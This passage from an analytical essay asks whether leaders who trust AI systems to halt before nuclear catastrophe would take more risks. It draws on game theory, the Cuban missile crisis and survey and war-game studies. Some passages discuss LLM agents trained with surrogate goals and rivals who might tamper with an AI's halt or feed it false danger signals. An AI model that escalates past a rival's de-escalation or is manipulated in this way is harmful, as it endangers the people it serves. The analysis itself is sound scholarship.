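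If better halts reduce *c* to just under 2.6 per cent, the late setting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both leaders then choose it, and the overall risk rises to 2.6 per cent. Catastrophe is now about four times as likely as before, although the late setting is about four times safer and both leaders judged the danger correctly. The overall risk falls below its old level only if *c* falls below 0.66 per cent.

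Mistaken trust does more damage. If both leaders think *c* is 2 per cent when it is actually 10, both stop late and run a 10 per cent risk. That is 15 times the risk they would have run if they had known the true value.

Leaders may not choose at random. They might fall into a pattern in which one side always stops late and the other early, which is safe in this simple game. But the side that stops early loses every time, so it has a reason to break the pattern.

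Choosing a late stop point is a form of strategic delegation, which means gaining an advantage by acting through a delegate whose instructions differ from one's own preferences. A leader who rates catastrophe at −19 could tell the delegate to treat it as −5, raising the delegate's limit from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent (one in six). This helps against a rival whose delegate still has a 5 per cent limit. If the rival does the same, neither side has an advantage and both are in more danger. Computer scientists have begun to study situations in which several people each act through a machine, and *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives the example of autonomous vehicles that share a road.

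### Would verified stop points calm the contest?

If inspectors could confirm each side's stop point, leaders would at least know what they were facing. This would help most when *c* is low. Each leader then does best by stopping late, although both would be better off if both stopped early, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe a known remedy. Each side instructs its delegate to cooperate if the other delegate has the identical instruction, and otherwise not to. For stop points, the instruction would be to stop early only if the rival's delegate has the same instruction. Neither side could gain by changing it, provided that each could read the other's instructions.

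The remedy is less attractive when the contest is chicken. Matching early settings give each side 0.5, but a leader who expects to win expects to get 1 by holding out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a gain in agreeing to take turns or toss a coin. Drivers may also claim to expect a win when they don't, because the claim strengthens their position.

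Verification could start a race to commit first, because if one side locks in a late stop point and proves it, the rival's best reply is to stop early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that being able to inspect another side's decision procedure may make aggressive commitments more attractive because they are easier to believe, and that it also lets the parties confirm cooperative ones.

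A delay in verification would make such a race especially dangerous. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something they both want. If each binds its successor before it can check what the other has done, the demands are incompatible and neither can withdraw. An escape clause may not help, because a side that will drop its demand when challenged gives its rival a reason to challenge it. Each may therefore prefer a commitment with no way out.

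Checking a stop point would be hard in any case, because an inspection shows only that day's setting and a government could change it the next morning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, favour promises that others can check afterwards from what happened, since checking how a delegate makes decisions takes far more access to its workings. Rivals could check a promise to stop early this way, but only once a crisis had reached the promised stop point. Verified settings therefore look most useful where both sides already want to stop early but doubt each other.

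### Fewer nuclear dangers, more conventional wars

If two rivals trust that both their AI systems will stop short of catastrophe, smaller conflicts between them could also become more likely. According to the stability–instability paradox, an idea usually traced to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in the 1960s, the safer two nuclear states feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight each other in smaller ways. Two trusted halts would add to that sense of safety.

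Schram's model shows why the result can differ between disputes. To deter a challenger who wants some territory, a defender must arm enough that it is willing to fight and that the challenger would not find fighting worthwhile. Each condition sets a minimum for *p*, the defender's chance of winning if the war ends conventionally.

The conditions simplify if both sides have the same stakes and costs and the constant that sets the pace of conventional fighting equals 1. Let *v* be the value of the territory, and let *k* and *x* be the conventional cost and the expected nuclear cost of fighting per unit of time. The defender will fight if *p* is at least 1 − *v* / (*k* + *x*), and the challenger will not challenge a defender who is willing to fight if *p* is at least *v* / (*k* + *x*).

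To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose *k* is 1 and *x* is 0.5. If halts on both sides then prevent nine in ten nuclear endings, *x* falls to 0.05.

| Territory | Needed for the defender to fight | Needed to put the challenger off | Needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable (*v* = 0.9), no halts | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Valuable, with halts | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| Minor (*v* = 0.45), no halts | 70% | 30% | 70% |
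| Minor, with halts | 57% | 43% | 57% |

Even without the halts, the defender is willing to fight for valuable territory, and the difficulty is frightening the challenger. The halts make war less frightening, so the defender needs much stronger conventional forces to deter a challenge. When the territory is minor, the challenger doubts that the defender would fight at all. The halts make the defender more willing to fight, which makes deterrence easier. Schram suggests West Germany during the Cold War as an example of territory both sides valued highly, and crises outside Europe as examples of lower stakes.

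Schram proves that, across all disputes, wars occur in fewer cases as nuclear danger rises. Good halts would lower that danger, so some disputes that would have stayed peaceful would become wars. Each war would be less likely to turn nuclear, but many people would still die.

In an extension of the model, the defender chooses the level of nuclear danger, setting it higher when it needs to frighten the challenger and lower when it needs to make itself willing to fight. A government with an AI delegate might therefore switch off the AI's halt in a dispute over a vital ally and advertise the halt in a dispute over a distant one.

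The paradox leaves open how governments would fight these wars. Powell finds that nuclear danger limits violence, which fits the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Schram finds that the danger may also lead states to use more force, because a quick victory leaves less time for an accident. His example is the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, when the Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops and defeated the revolutionaries in eight days. When his son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that possibly "they simply did not have time to do so". Schram acknowledges that a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly. If nuclear danger was one of them, trusting AI systems to stop short of catastrophe would weaken that reason, and a government might let a war last longer.

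The model applies to disputes between two nuclear states over stakes short of survival. It lets only the defender arm, and Schram notes that some results can fail if the challenger can arm too. Two governments with AI delegates might both build up their forces, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

### Keeping the fear and removing the harm

A halt reduces both the danger of a clash and the fear of one. A proposal called a safe Pareto improvement is meant to reduce the danger while keeping the fear. The delegates bargain as if a clash would be catastrophic, but if they do clash, the outcome is harmless. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the delegates would have played, so the two sides need not agree on who would have won.

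Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both send armies, the resulting war is worth −3 to each. If only one demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also send their leaders without armies, and if both leaders claimed the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1. Neither country normally sends its leaders unarmed, because an unarmed country is open to invasion.

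The parliaments can agree to forbid armies and tell both commissions to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as though it were worth −3. The commissions face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should demand and yield exactly as they would have. But when both demand, the real result is worth 1 to each country instead of −3.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would break out one time in 16. Replacing war with the harmless clash raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1 without making either country a tougher or weaker bargainer.

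AI delegates in a crisis could substitute a simulated war for a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that bargain as they would have anyway and, if bargaining fails, accept the result of the simulation instead of fighting. It mentions single combat as a possible, though imperfect, historical precedent.

#### What the substitute requires

The players need another outcome to put in place of catastrophe. Plain chicken gives each player only two actions, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show that most methods for doing this then fail. A spare option that nobody would normally choose can help, as the unarmed leaders do in the desert. Payments between the players can also help in some lopsided versions of the game. In a symmetric version, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find no improvement through payments alone, but the players could sell an outsider a contract that pays out if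 both would have held course. The players would then avoid the crash but pay the outsider roughly the equivalent of their losses from it, and it is difficult to imagine two governments paying the equivalent of a nuclear war.

Their 2025 paper shows another way: if both sides can prove what they would have done by default, and can bind themselves to act on that information, they can improve on any game in which one plausible outcome is worse for everybody than another. The standard game of chicken qualifies, because both drivers prefer a mutual swerve to a crash. However, it is difficult to prove what a delegate would have done in a crisis that never took place.

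The same paper has an example similar to the two navies in a strait. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, the clash is worth −10 to each. The countries could instead first write down their moves, which does no harm in itself, and let the written moves determine what they do in reality. When both write "navy", they fight with a probability of five in eight and otherwise settle for joint control, so the average result is −5.5 instead of −10. Both sides gain without agreeing on who is likelier to yield, but much of the danger remains.

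The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each side's instructions must depend on the other's. Otherwise Aliceland could sign the agreement and then send an army against an unarmed rival. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises. But no court can compel a nuclear power, and a government that has lost a simulated war still has its real weapons.

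The delegate must then treat the harmless substitute as seriously as the thing it replaces. Tobias Baumann proposed a version of this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* in 2017. An agent adopts a "surrogate goal", something its owner does not care about, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one obstacle, since the two sides often do not know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

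*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build surrogate goals into AI agents based on language models. In one example, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves a market. The agent should respond the same way if the competitor instead threatens to burn $100. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally costly harmless one, and checked whether the agent gave in equally often to both.

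Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it further on suitable examples or splitting the task into three separate steps: detecting the harmless threat, translating it into the normal one, and responding to the translation. In the three-step method, the model that responded had no information that the original threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues had worried that a model with this information might be less likely to give in. The same worry applies to leaders who trust a halt, since they also know that the danger is smaller than it looks. The scenarios were written threats with two possible answers, so the results show that the technique can work in a simple setting, but not how it would perform in a military crisis.

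#### Whether it invites more threats

Leaders would know about the substitute even if their delegates behaved as though it did not exist. In the desert example, suppose that Aliceland appoints a commission that always demands the desert, while Bobbesia's commission still demands it a quarter of the time. If a clash means war, Aliceland averages 0.75, the same as before. If the clash is harmless, it averages 1.75. Bobbesia would soon want a commission that always demands the desert too.

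The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody has limited the possible harm. The other side will join only if joining does not encourage its rival to demand more. One possible test is whether a side demands what it would have demanded if its rival had refused to join. A stricter test is whether it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would refuse. A government that demands 60 per cent of a territory whether or not its rival joins would pass the first test. It would fail the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that there would be no protection.

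*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies delegates that renegotiate after their demands collide. Under certain conditions, each side would choose to take part, and neither would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The two sides must commit independently, and each must be able to check how the other's delegate would have behaved against a different commitment. Each must also believe that a rival who refuses to take part will not bargain harder in response.

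The order of decisions may also matter. If a government gives its delegate a surrogate goal and then lets it decide what to demand, the delegate sets the demands while treating the harmless threat as a real loss. If the leaders set the demands first, they know that a clash will do them little harm. They might also start disputes they would otherwise have avoided, or get used to making large demands and do the same in a crisis with a rival that had never agreed to the substitute.

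## Whether fear of losing control restrained leaders in past crises

Trust that AI systems will stop short of catastrophe can embolden leaders only if fear of losing control was holding them back. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case to check. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October, President John F. Kennedy demanded the missiles' removal and announced a naval blockade of the island. Six days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them.

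### What Kennedy and Khrushchev knew

On the day the blockade began, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 per cent, according to the histories that Dixit and colleagues used. Others attribute to him a later estimate of "between one out of three and even". His advisers had at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy came to favour a blockade, partly because the CIA believed that some of the missiles already worked and the Soviets might fire them if attacked. In the second week he seemed always to choose the mildest option he was offered.

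Much of this caution could have come from fear of a deliberate Soviet reply. The instructions for the blockade are better evidence that Kennedy's government feared losing control. It wanted the navy's ships to stay close to Cuba, which would give the Soviets more time to reconsider. It also wanted them to let obviously civilian cargo through and to cripple rather than sink any ship that resisted. The navy mostly followed its usual procedures anyway.

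The Soviet Presidium, the country's top decision-making body, resolved not to let the crisis lead to war before Kennedy announced the blockade. The most frightening incidents came five days later, so they can't explain that decision, though they may explain why Khrushchev settled when he did. The Presidium also twice drafted and then cancelled orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion.

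On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He then also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think he was emboldened by the navy's gentle enforcement of the blockade and by conciliatory articles in American newspapers, one of which proposed this exchange. So Khrushchev did ask for more when he saw less danger, although he had also learned from the article that he might get a better bargain.

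Both governments lost control of events on 27 October. Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. A Soviet officer in Cuba, reading his instructions more broadly than Moscow intended, shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Pauly and McDermott note that the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required them.

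Kennedy combined a concession with pressure. He secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey, but he wanted an answer within a day, and his government was preparing an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. His adviser McGeorge Bundy had warned, "A plateau here is the most dangerous thing." Fear of losing control can evidently make leaders hurry as well as hold back. A halt that eased this fear might have given Kennedy more time.

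Neither leader knew about the worst danger that day. A Soviet submarine near the blockade line carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. Dixit and colleagues report one account in which American aircraft dropped flares to light their photographs, and the submarine's captain mistook the flares for an attack. He ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw the American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order. In the older version, Arkhipov refused his consent to fire. If the first account is right, a system set to halt at warning shots would not have halted, because nobody would have classed photography as escalation.

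Daniel Ellsberg, a junior member of a working group on the Cuban missile crisis, put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He and his immediate superiors thought Khrushchev would have to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. The much higher estimates of senior officials astonished him. He later decided they had been right, and that he hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control. His case fits the idea that people who believe events are under control see less danger, but he wasn't making the decisions.

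### A model of the thirteen days

Dixit and colleagues modeled the crisis as a game of chicken lasting 13 days. On each day, both leaders choose whether to concede. If neither does, war breaks out with a probability that rises daily. A leader gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding alone. In a war, each side loses between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own loss. One leader in ten would lose less from war than from conceding, and so never concedes.

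The solution works backwards from the last day. Each day has a cut-off, and leaders whose war costs exceed it concede. With these payoffs, the final cut-off is the square root of the previous day's. For instance, if the leaders still holding out have war costs of up to 1.8, the final cut-off is about 1.34. Each leader then has only about a one-in-four chance of conceding on the last day, because the more fearful leaders have already conceded.

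The resulting risk of war is close to 60 per cent over the whole crisis, and close to 50 per cent on Saturday 27 October alone if the crisis gets that far. These figures depend heavily on the daily risks, which the researchers call an informed guess. They set the initial risk at 1 per cent, used Kennedy's estimates as a guide to the middle days, and raised the risk sharply on 26 and 27 October. They made war certain on the 28th if nobody conceded, because the American invasion plans would then have gone ahead. War on the Saturday requires both leaders to hold out, so the risk they assumed for that day must have been at least as high as the resulting figure of about 50 per cent. Varying the greatest possible loss from war between 5 and 20 made little difference.

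The model also assumes that both leaders know how the danger is rising, so holding out counts as a sign of toughness. If the Soviets decided to concede on 22 October, their cost of war would be about 4.3, which is closer to the cost of conceding than to the maximum. But Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that both sides may have underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the last two days.

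Adding a halt to the model shows how much leaders' sense of safety could affect the risk of war. Suppose both leaders believe that a halt will stop nine runaway escalations in ten and leave each side with 0. Each would lose at most 10 in a war, so they expect to lose no more than 1 from a runaway escalation, which is what they would lose by conceding. Neither then has a reason to concede, and the crisis is certain to run out of control by the thirteenth day. The chance of war is 10 per cent if the leaders are right about the halt and 50 per cent if it works only half the time. Both figures are below the original crisis's 60 per cent, but only because that crisis was so dangerous. In a milder crisis with the same payoffs and a 5 per cent risk of war, adding a halt would double the risk to 10 per cent even if it worked as well as the leaders believed.

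### Three sources of risk and the illusion of control

Pauly and McDermott would replace Schelling's slippery slope with a series of ledges, because even after an accident, war starts only if leaders choose it. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and must decide whether to climb back up or go further down. After the Soviet officer shot down the U-2, for example, Kennedy still had to decide whether to retaliate.

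Accidents are the first of the three sources of risk. Leaders can make them more likely by raising alert levels, moving forces close to the enemy or letting pilots fly at enemy aircraft.

A leader can also lose self-control, or stay calm but act on a false alarm. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet ambassador told the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that his superiors in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Pauly and McDermott report that anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. Trusting an AI system to stop short of catastrophe would reduce a leader's fear but not their anger.

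Finally, leaders can lose control of others. A commander may exceed his orders or have authority to act without asking. Leaders don't control their rival either, so a limited attack may cross a line the attacker didn't know was there.

Two biases could lead leaders to underrate the danger from accidents. One is the illusion of control, or overestimating one's own influence over events. Pauly and McDermott think that people at the top of hierarchies are prone to it, and that the way people become leaders favours narcissists, who exaggerate their own skill. The other is seeing a rival as more united and disciplined than it is. A leader with both biases would expect few accidents on their own side and interpret the rival's accidents as deliberate.

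Leaders don't always make the second mistake. When a tougher letter from Khrushchev followed his first during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers concluded that hardliners had forced it on him, or even that he was no longer in charge. In fact the Presidium had discussed and approved both letters, so the Americans had overestimated the disorder in Moscow, at least on this point.

### How AI could add danger while leaders feel safer

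Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies this psychology to AI. He expects AI to make crises depend more on chance because it speeds up fighting, leaves less time for decisions, spreads false information, and gives attackers new ways to deceive warning systems or corrupt their data. A government might then have too little time to notice that its rival was signalling restraint.

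The same technology could reassure its users. It can sort through more information than a tired staff can, which can ease the strain on a leader. Johnson thinks people also defer to machines because they assume the output is based on hard science, can't follow the calculations, or fear being outsmarted. He expects people to cling to an "illusory veneer" of control as machines take over more of the judgement.

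More information about the visible part of a crisis can make a leader more confident about all of it. If a system had tracked every ship around Cuba, Kennedy might reasonably have felt more in command, but he still would not have known about the nuclear torpedo, because nobody on the American side did.

Leaders who trust their AI systems to halt before catastrophe could underestimate the risk of a crisis even more. Suppose AI doubles the risk that a crisis escalates out of control from 10 to 20 per cent, not counting the halt, and a leader believes the halt will stop nine in ten of these escalations. The leader then believes the risk is 2 per cent, a fifth of what it was before AI. If the halt actually works half the time, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as before AI.

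Johnson describes his argument as mostly deductive, and he is writing about AI that speeds up war or launches weapons, not AI with orders to stop. He also mentions an opposing effect: when the danger is outside both leaders' control, a crisis may become less of a test of will, and stepping back may do less damage to a leader's reputation. A halt by the AI could give a leader a similar excuse to retreat.

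### The doubters

The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked the idea of accidental war in a winter 1990–91 article. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) return to his argument in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable of political scientists. Trachtenberg argued that the theory rested to an extraordinary degree on the July 1914 crisis, in which military plans had supposedly swept statesmen into the First World War. He found little basis for this. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to keep the peace and let events take their course, so there was "only an abdication of control". Other scholars dispute his reading.

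If Trachtenberg is right, leaders may have less reason to fear losing control than Schelling supposed. But the argument about AI depends on what leaders feared, and even a mistaken fear can restrain them. Trachtenberg also thought leaders take more care when they expect later generations to hold them responsible. On his view, trusting an AI system to stop short of catastrophe might be dangerous for another reason, because a leader could let events take their course and regard the outcome as the machine's responsibility.

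According to the review essay *Just Like Yesterday?*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons help states to deter attacks but not to compel a rival to change course, largely because the side defending the status quo tends to care more. They have also called brinkmanship a myth because they think leaders in a crisis try to keep control and so seldom make threats that leave something to chance.

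This counts against the claim that brinkmanship wins concessions. It counts less against the claim that fear restrains leaders, since leaders who feared losing control would presumably try to keep it. States in Powell's auction model may also stop well short of the most risk they would accept, or stay out altogether, so brinkmanship theory would predict a reluctance to run risks. But leaders who simply disliked war and had never thought about accidents would behave in much the same way. Pauly and McDermott answer Sechser and Fuhrmann differently, saying that chance can enter a crisis even when leaders are trying to keep it out.

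Attempts to fake a loss of control have a poor record. In 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. He sent 18 nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace and told Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control". A North Vietnamese official later said his government hadn't believed it, because American troops were steadily going home. Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, suspects threats that leave something to chance neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Leaders assume their rivals are competent, and under pressure they may not notice a subtle threat.

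Rovner thinks a simpler fear, that of the weapons themselves, explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do. AI systems that stop short of catastrophe might leave this fear largely intact, since a leader can trust a machine to prevent accidents and still be horrified at ordering a strike. Pauly and McDermott reply that the overall effect of these emotions is unclear, and that luck may have mattered more than people like to admit.

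*Just Like Yesterday?* comes closest to stating the link between fear of losing control and restraint that the argument about AI depends on. The essay reviews four books whose authors doubt that nuclear weapons have made states less competitive, and it finds that parts of the books still treat fear of inadvertent escalation as a restraint on war. It concludes that war between nuclear states should remain unlikely where that fear lasts. The essay calls this discussion preliminary and notes a tension in the theory, because war becomes more likely if both sides deliberately run risks at the same time.

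Some of the disagreement may arise because crises differ in important ways, especially in whether either side could gain by using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. In 1962 neither side had much to gain from striking first, and control was poor, so the main danger was that the crisis would escalate beyond leaders' control. In the Kargil War of 1999, India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, even though this led to more deaths. It mainly feared that Pakistan would deliberately use a nuclear weapon if Indian troops crossed. In the 2017 stand-off between India and China at Doklam, leaders had little reason to expect nuclear use, whether deliberate or through loss of control.

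A halt would weaken an important restraint in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. At Kargil, however, an AI delegate ordered never to cross the Line of Control would have enforced a limit that India had already chosen, and India would still have had the same reason to respect it.

### What a few crises can establish

The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is weak evidence about how dangerous it was. Peace had a 40 per cent chance if the risk of war was 60 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance if the risk was 1 per cent. It was therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the lower estimate, which isn't enough to outweigh good reasons for believing the higher one.

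A longer run of peaceful endings is stronger evidence, but only against a very high risk of war. Ten crises that each carried a 60 per cent risk of war would all end peacefully about once in 10,000 times, while ten that each carried a 5 per cent risk would all end peacefully about 60 per cent of the time.

It is hard to separate fear of losing control from a leader's other motives. In October 1962, Kennedy feared accidents, Soviet retaliation and the effect of looking weak just before congressional elections, and we can't observe what he would have done if only one of these had been different. The record also leaves out crises that never happened because a leader was too frightened to start them. If fear restrains leaders most by keeping them from starting crises, a study of famous crises will understate its effect.

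The war in Ukraine gives some evidence of how leaders act as their fear fades. The United States first sent body armour and ammunition, then portable missiles, longer-range rockets and tanks. By 2023, Pauly and McDermott observe in the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, American officials had become more confident that President Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats were bluffs. They warn against learning too much from this, because Putin himself may not know what he would do until somebody crosses a line. The sequence fits the idea that leaders go further as they become less afraid. But Ukraine's needs were also changing, and the officials mainly feared that Putin would choose to retaliate, which no halt on the American side could have prevented.

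## Survey experiments and war games with people

Experimenters can put many people into the same invented crisis and change one detail, which is impossible with a real crisis like that of October 1962. In such experiments, machines have launched weapons, flown without crews or analysed information for a government. The experiments below bear on whether fear restrains people and on how people react to machines in a crisis. None of them gave players a system that would stop short of catastrophe, so we can only infer how people would behave with one.

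### A machine that launches by itself

An automatic launch system is a military version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether such a system frightens people more than an ordinary nuclear threat. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, which Britain and the other NATO members have promised to defend. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

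In September 2023, 800 UK citizens read two versions of the story. In the first, the threat was ambiguous and Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of a NATO attack. Half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that an AI system would have the final say and would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected an attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order was real.

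After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after the explicit threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation had a separate effect. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

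So people were less willing to go ahead when they had reason to see more danger, as the argument about brinkmanship requires. But many were unmoved, and the researchers estimated that the perceived chance of nuclear use accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect.

Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens, but removed the sentences about who had the final say because a real system might include an override. In October 2024 they gave the softer wording to 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both explicit versions in random order.

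| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher perceived chance of nuclear use | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| More willingness to back down | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Higher perceived chance of an accidental launch | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (28.2% against 26.3%) |

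The story in the 2024 survey of the public never mentioned an override, so the survey doesn't show that people are less afraid of a machine that somebody could still stop. The result for willingness to back down also pointed the same way as in 2023, though it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The MPs' responses are more puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. In the published version of the research, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred to be safe. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

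The public and the MPs also differed about the risk of a mistaken launch when NATO had not crossed the line. The public thought the machine was much more likely than Putin to make this mistake. The MPs saw little difference, perhaps because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly before switching it on. If politicians are equally confident that a halt would be well tested, they may trust it more readily than voters would. But the sample of 117 MPs could easily have been too small to detect a modest difference in their views.

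In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and admit that the results were somewhat inconsistent.

### Why a machine that stops might not do the reverse

If a machine that will launch makes people more afraid, knowing that a machine will stop should reduce their fear. Even with Putin in control, the MPs put the chance of an accidental launch at about 26 per cent. If they believed that a halt would catch nine accidents in ten, they should lower that estimate to under 3 per cent. A halt against accidents would not affect the chance that Putin would carry out his threat, which they put at 38.5 per cent.

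The inference is plausible, but nobody in these surveys read about a machine designed to stop short of catastrophe. If the MPs backed down because a computer's behaviour is hard to predict, a computer programmed to stop might make them nervous too. The public might also doubt that it would stop, given how accident-prone they thought the machine designed to launch was.

Another difficulty is whether a rival would believe what a government says about its system. The respondents were told that two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed that the launch system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a real government would be unlikely to share the source code, and that it might bluff about having such a system to gain the advantage without the risk. A government whose system would halt short of catastrophe would be tempted to hide that fact. A rival might therefore believe an announcement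 of a halt more easily than an announcement of a doomsday machine, or might suspect a trick.

The respondents were also judging the enemy's AI system, whereas a leader who trusts an AI system to halt would usually be trusting their own, with test results from their own engineers. That reassurance could make a leader bolder even if the rival remained as frightened as before, but these surveys did not vary what Britain had.

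### Players who command automated forces

In a war game, unlike a survey, players can give machines orders. The research organisation RAND ran a war game about a conventional conflict for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used this choice to signal resolve. The contest over stop points described earlier also depends on using machines' settings to signal resolve.

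The machines' speed also led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. An AI delegate with this weakness might keep escalating after the rival had begun to back down, and reach its stop point unnecessarily.

The report calls itself exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. It can show that players might use autonomy settings as signals, but not how often they would. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players reached their decisions.

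Schwartz and Horowitz describe another set of games, in which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Players this willing to interfere with a command system might also interfere with the halt in a rival's AI. If halting ends the contest, they could win without disabling the halt, by feeding the AI false signs of danger so that it stops.

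### Fewer deaths, milder responses

Drones are a different kind of safeguard, since they keep crews out of danger but don't change the crisis itself. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the absence of a crew could explain such a difference. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four.

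All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if three of them would have proposed a strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft games only once in 35 times. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

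The discussions give some of the best evidence here that fear of escalation restrains people. All four drone teams worried that retaliation would start a larger conflict, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that had lost a crew had the same worry and struck anyway, but one of them planned to hit only a single missile site, from friendly airspace, to avoid "flaring things up". The deaths seem to have convinced that team to attack, but fear of escalation limited the size of the attack.

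An incident causes much less anger when no crew is aboard. Trusting an AI system to stop short of catastrophe would not reduce that anger, so the most dangerous case could be a government that loses a crew while trusting its AI to stop. A government whose AI commanded only uncrewed ships would have less to be angry about.

Safer incidents may also happen more often. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expect little retaliation. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. He has described the increase in frequency as moral hazard, according to Boston University's account of one of his talks. If drones triple the number of incidents, the overall danger falls only if each incident is less than a third as likely to turn into a war.

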